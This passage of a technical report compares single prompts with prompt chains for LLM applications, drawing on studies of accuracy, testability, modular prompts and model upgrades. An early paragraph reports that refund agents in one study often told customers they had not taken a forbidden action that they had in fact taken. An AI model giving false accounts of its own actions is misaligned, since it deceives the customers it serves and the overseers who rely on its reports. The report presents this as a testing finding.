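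The mixed design is worse than the original pipeline in one respect. Its tone rules share a prompt with five decision rules, so editing them could change a decision. In return, the model making those decisions can read the customer's own words.

The team should also check that each reply matches what the system did. In 26% of the conversations where Huyut's agents broke a rule, the agent told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then wrote that the deadline had passed. This was most common in the set-up where the model wrote a list of actions and a message in one response (41% of violations). There, the model sometimes corrected its date calculation halfway through the message. The customer's scripted second message assumed that the bank had refused, which may have encouraged these denials. In the mixed design, code can issue or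 refuse the refund first and then send the result to the model that writes the reply, so a test can compare the reply with the result.

### Direct comparisons of single prompts and chains

Several studies have compared a single prompt with a chain of prompts on the same task. *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) used both designs to summarise a month of education research. The chain, which grouped papers by theme, summarised each theme and then assembled a report, succeeded in its only run. The single prompt failed in three of its six runs. These success rates of 100% and 50% are weak evidence that the chain is more reliable, because a chain that failed half the time would also have had an even chance of succeeding in one run.

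Lazarev also specified different report structures. The chain was meant to produce a paragraph on each theme and a conclusion, while the single prompt specified that the report should not be broken down by theme. Two of the three failures were theme summaries without the final synthesis, which is close to the main body the chain was meant to produce. Among successful runs, similarity to an expert's report was almost the same, at 0.507 for the chain and 0.486 for the single prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

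Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, compared two ways of explaining a failure in a company's business software from six symptoms. One used four GPT-5 calls in sequence to find the cause, rank its severity, plan repairs and write a report. The other did all four jobs in one call. A judging model rated the chain's result better in 80 of 100 trials, equal in 19 and worse in one.

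All 100 trials used the same description of the same failure, so they show a consistent preference on that case, but not that chains are better in general. The judge was also GPT-5, and Freeman and colleagues warn that it may favour longer and more structured answers.

A second chain in the same study did worse than a single call. It extracted facts from a request for a project plan, then wrote the plan from those facts alone. The judge preferred this chain in 34 trials and the single call in 41, often because the chain had dropped requirements such as monitoring and security. When the researchers also gave the writing step the original request, the judge preferred the chain in eight of ten trials. Every call in the successful four-call chain also received the full description of the failure.

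The benefit of splitting a task also depends on the model. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question directly, with all the steps listed in one prompt, or with a separate call for each step. The researchers checked the steps by hand, so a bad plan couldn't explain a wrong answer. These are the average changes in accuracy compared with answering directly, counting each dataset equally:

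| Model | Steps listed in one prompt | Separate call for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.7 points | +14.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The open models improved by similar amounts with one call or several, so much of the benefit may have come from spelling out the steps, though the one-prompt version also included worked examples. The three leading models at the time gained little or nothing from the list of steps and lost about three points with separate calls. Answering factual questions from memory is very different from applying refund rules, so the numbers are unlikely to be the same. Even so, results from small models, such as the rise from 62.5% to 86% that *EffGen* (2026) reports for a chain on a 7-billion-parameter model, may not carry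 over to larger ones.

Some comparisons change more than the number of model calls. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a pipeline produced fully correct code for 50.3% of 372 policies, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt. But the pipeline also had automatic validation and a description of the data format, both of which the single prompt lacked. In Huyut's comparison, the model got 90.5% of cases right when code gathered the records in advance and 88.8% when the model gathered them itself, a difference that could be due to chance. The model received the whole manual either way, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of dividing the rules.

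### Better output is not the same as better testability

These studies mostly measure output quality, but a chain that produces worse results can still be easier to debug. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to write code for a five-step data analysis, in 480 runs. A single prompt tended to complete the task more often than five prompts in sequence, because an error in one step stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run with a single prompt and none with five. But every failure occurred at the second step and involved an incorrect file path, which a developer could find in minutes. The study also did not let the models see an error and try again.

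None of the comparisons above measured testability. To measure it, researchers could insert the same 20 faults into both versions of the refund assistant, give two teams equal time and budgets, and record how many faults each team found, how long it took to trace them and how many fixes broke something else.

Madhwal and colleagues found that when a model's direct answer disagreed with its step-by-step answer, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong. Checking for this disagreement detected errors better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. The refund team could run the single prompt and the pipeline on the same unlabelled messages and have a person check the cases where they disagree, though this would miss mistakes that both versions make.

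### Composing a prompt from modules

The build program that Mahesh recommends for compiling prompts from separate files also guards against unreviewed changes.

The program saves the finished text of each prompt. On every later change, it compiles the prompt again and compares the result with the saved copy. If they differ, the build fails, so nobody can change the prompt without updating the copy that reviewers read.

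Mahesh also argues that a long prompt hides the "blast radius" of a change, meaning the range of behaviour it could affect. The program can list every product that includes an edited file, but it can't identify which behaviours will change, because the modules still end up in one prompt, where they can interfere with each other, as Lin and Liu found in *Instruction Bleed*. Mahesh's post describes engineering experience and reports no test results.

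Templates can also multiply the number of prompts to test. Mahesh's example includes a switch that controls whether the agent may recommend repairs. A template with five such switches can produce 32 prompts, and if one passes the tests, that is only indirect evidence that the others would.

### Shorter prompts and unwritten requirements

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends removing instructions that newer models don't need. Anthropic cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. It had found individual requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, other instruction files and the user disagreed. The model could usually infer what the user wanted, but had to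 work through the conflict to do so.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* gives similar advice. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and used 41% to 66% fewer tokens. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs and calls the figures directional. The guide recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. It also recommends keeping examples and style guidance that express a product requirement or correct a measured problem.

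Both companies know their models well, and a prompt with fewer rules has fewer conflicts to find. But an evaluation can detect a loss only in the behaviour it covers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's tests had missed the harm done by a length limit in the same prompt until engineers ran a broader set of tests.

Some of the replacement instructions are also harder to test. Claude Code's old prompt limited comments to one short line, which a script can check. Under the new one, the model should match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom", which takes a judging model or a person to check. The new instruction is probably better for users, because complex code sometimes needs a longer comment. In Willison's interview, Cat Wu described a similar change. The team had an instruction to always verify changes to a product's interface and replaced it with one about verifying larger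 changes, then Wu questioned what counts as large.

When a team deletes an instruction, the expected behaviour depends on the model's training, and the prompt no longer has a line to edit if something goes wrong. Suppose the shop deletes "keep replies short" because GPT-5.6 is already concise. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted responses. *Using GPT-6.2* describes the next version as more concise again and advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise". The shop's replies could therefore get longer and then shorter within a few months, with no edit to its prompt.

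The team should delete an instruction only if a test covers the behaviour, and should keep that test afterwards. Cutting the prompt from 40 rules to eight reduces the number of pairs of rules from 780 to 28, but the assistant still has to meet all 40 requirements. If a later model fails one of them, the team can add the instruction back.

### Maintaining prompts across models

Different models may need different prompts. Claude Code still uses the full system prompt for older models, according to Willison's interview. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* found that Claude Sonnet 5 complied most often with plain commands, while gpt-oss-120b did better when the instructions included reasons.

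If the shop uses a cheap model for simple requests and a stronger one for the rest, each with its own prompt, it has to make every policy change twice and run 400 tests instead of 200. Compiling both prompts from shared files would keep the policy text the same in both, but each model would still need its own tests. Moving a rule into code avoids the duplication, because both models can use the same check.

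Replacing a model can also change how the system handles the same prompt. GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models, but OpenAI warns that it may stop and ask for help when guidance is unclear or conflicting. Starting with GPT-6.2, one OpenAI interface places instructions from a particular field after the conversation. GPT-6.2 also doesn't accept a temperature setting, so a team that ran its tests at temperature zero would have to change its method.

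In a pipeline, a team can replace one model at a time. After replacing the classify stage's model, the team needs to run that stage's 40 tests, tests of later stages wherever the labels change, and a round of end-to-end tests. If something gets worse, the team knows which replacement to suspect. But if each of the four stages uses a different model, and each model changes twice a year, the team must run eight rounds of end-to-end tests a year. A single prompt, or a pipeline that uses one model throughout, needs two rounds.

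A model that does well in one design may not do well in another. In Huyut's tests, Qwen ranked first of four models when a reviewer checked its actions (93.6% of cases correct) and last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The evidence that set-ups affect models differently fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Huyut still recommends testing each model together with the system around it, so a team shouldn't choose a model for its pipeline from single-prompt scores alone. Willison reports that the Claude Code team runs all its evaluations before a new model replaces an old one.
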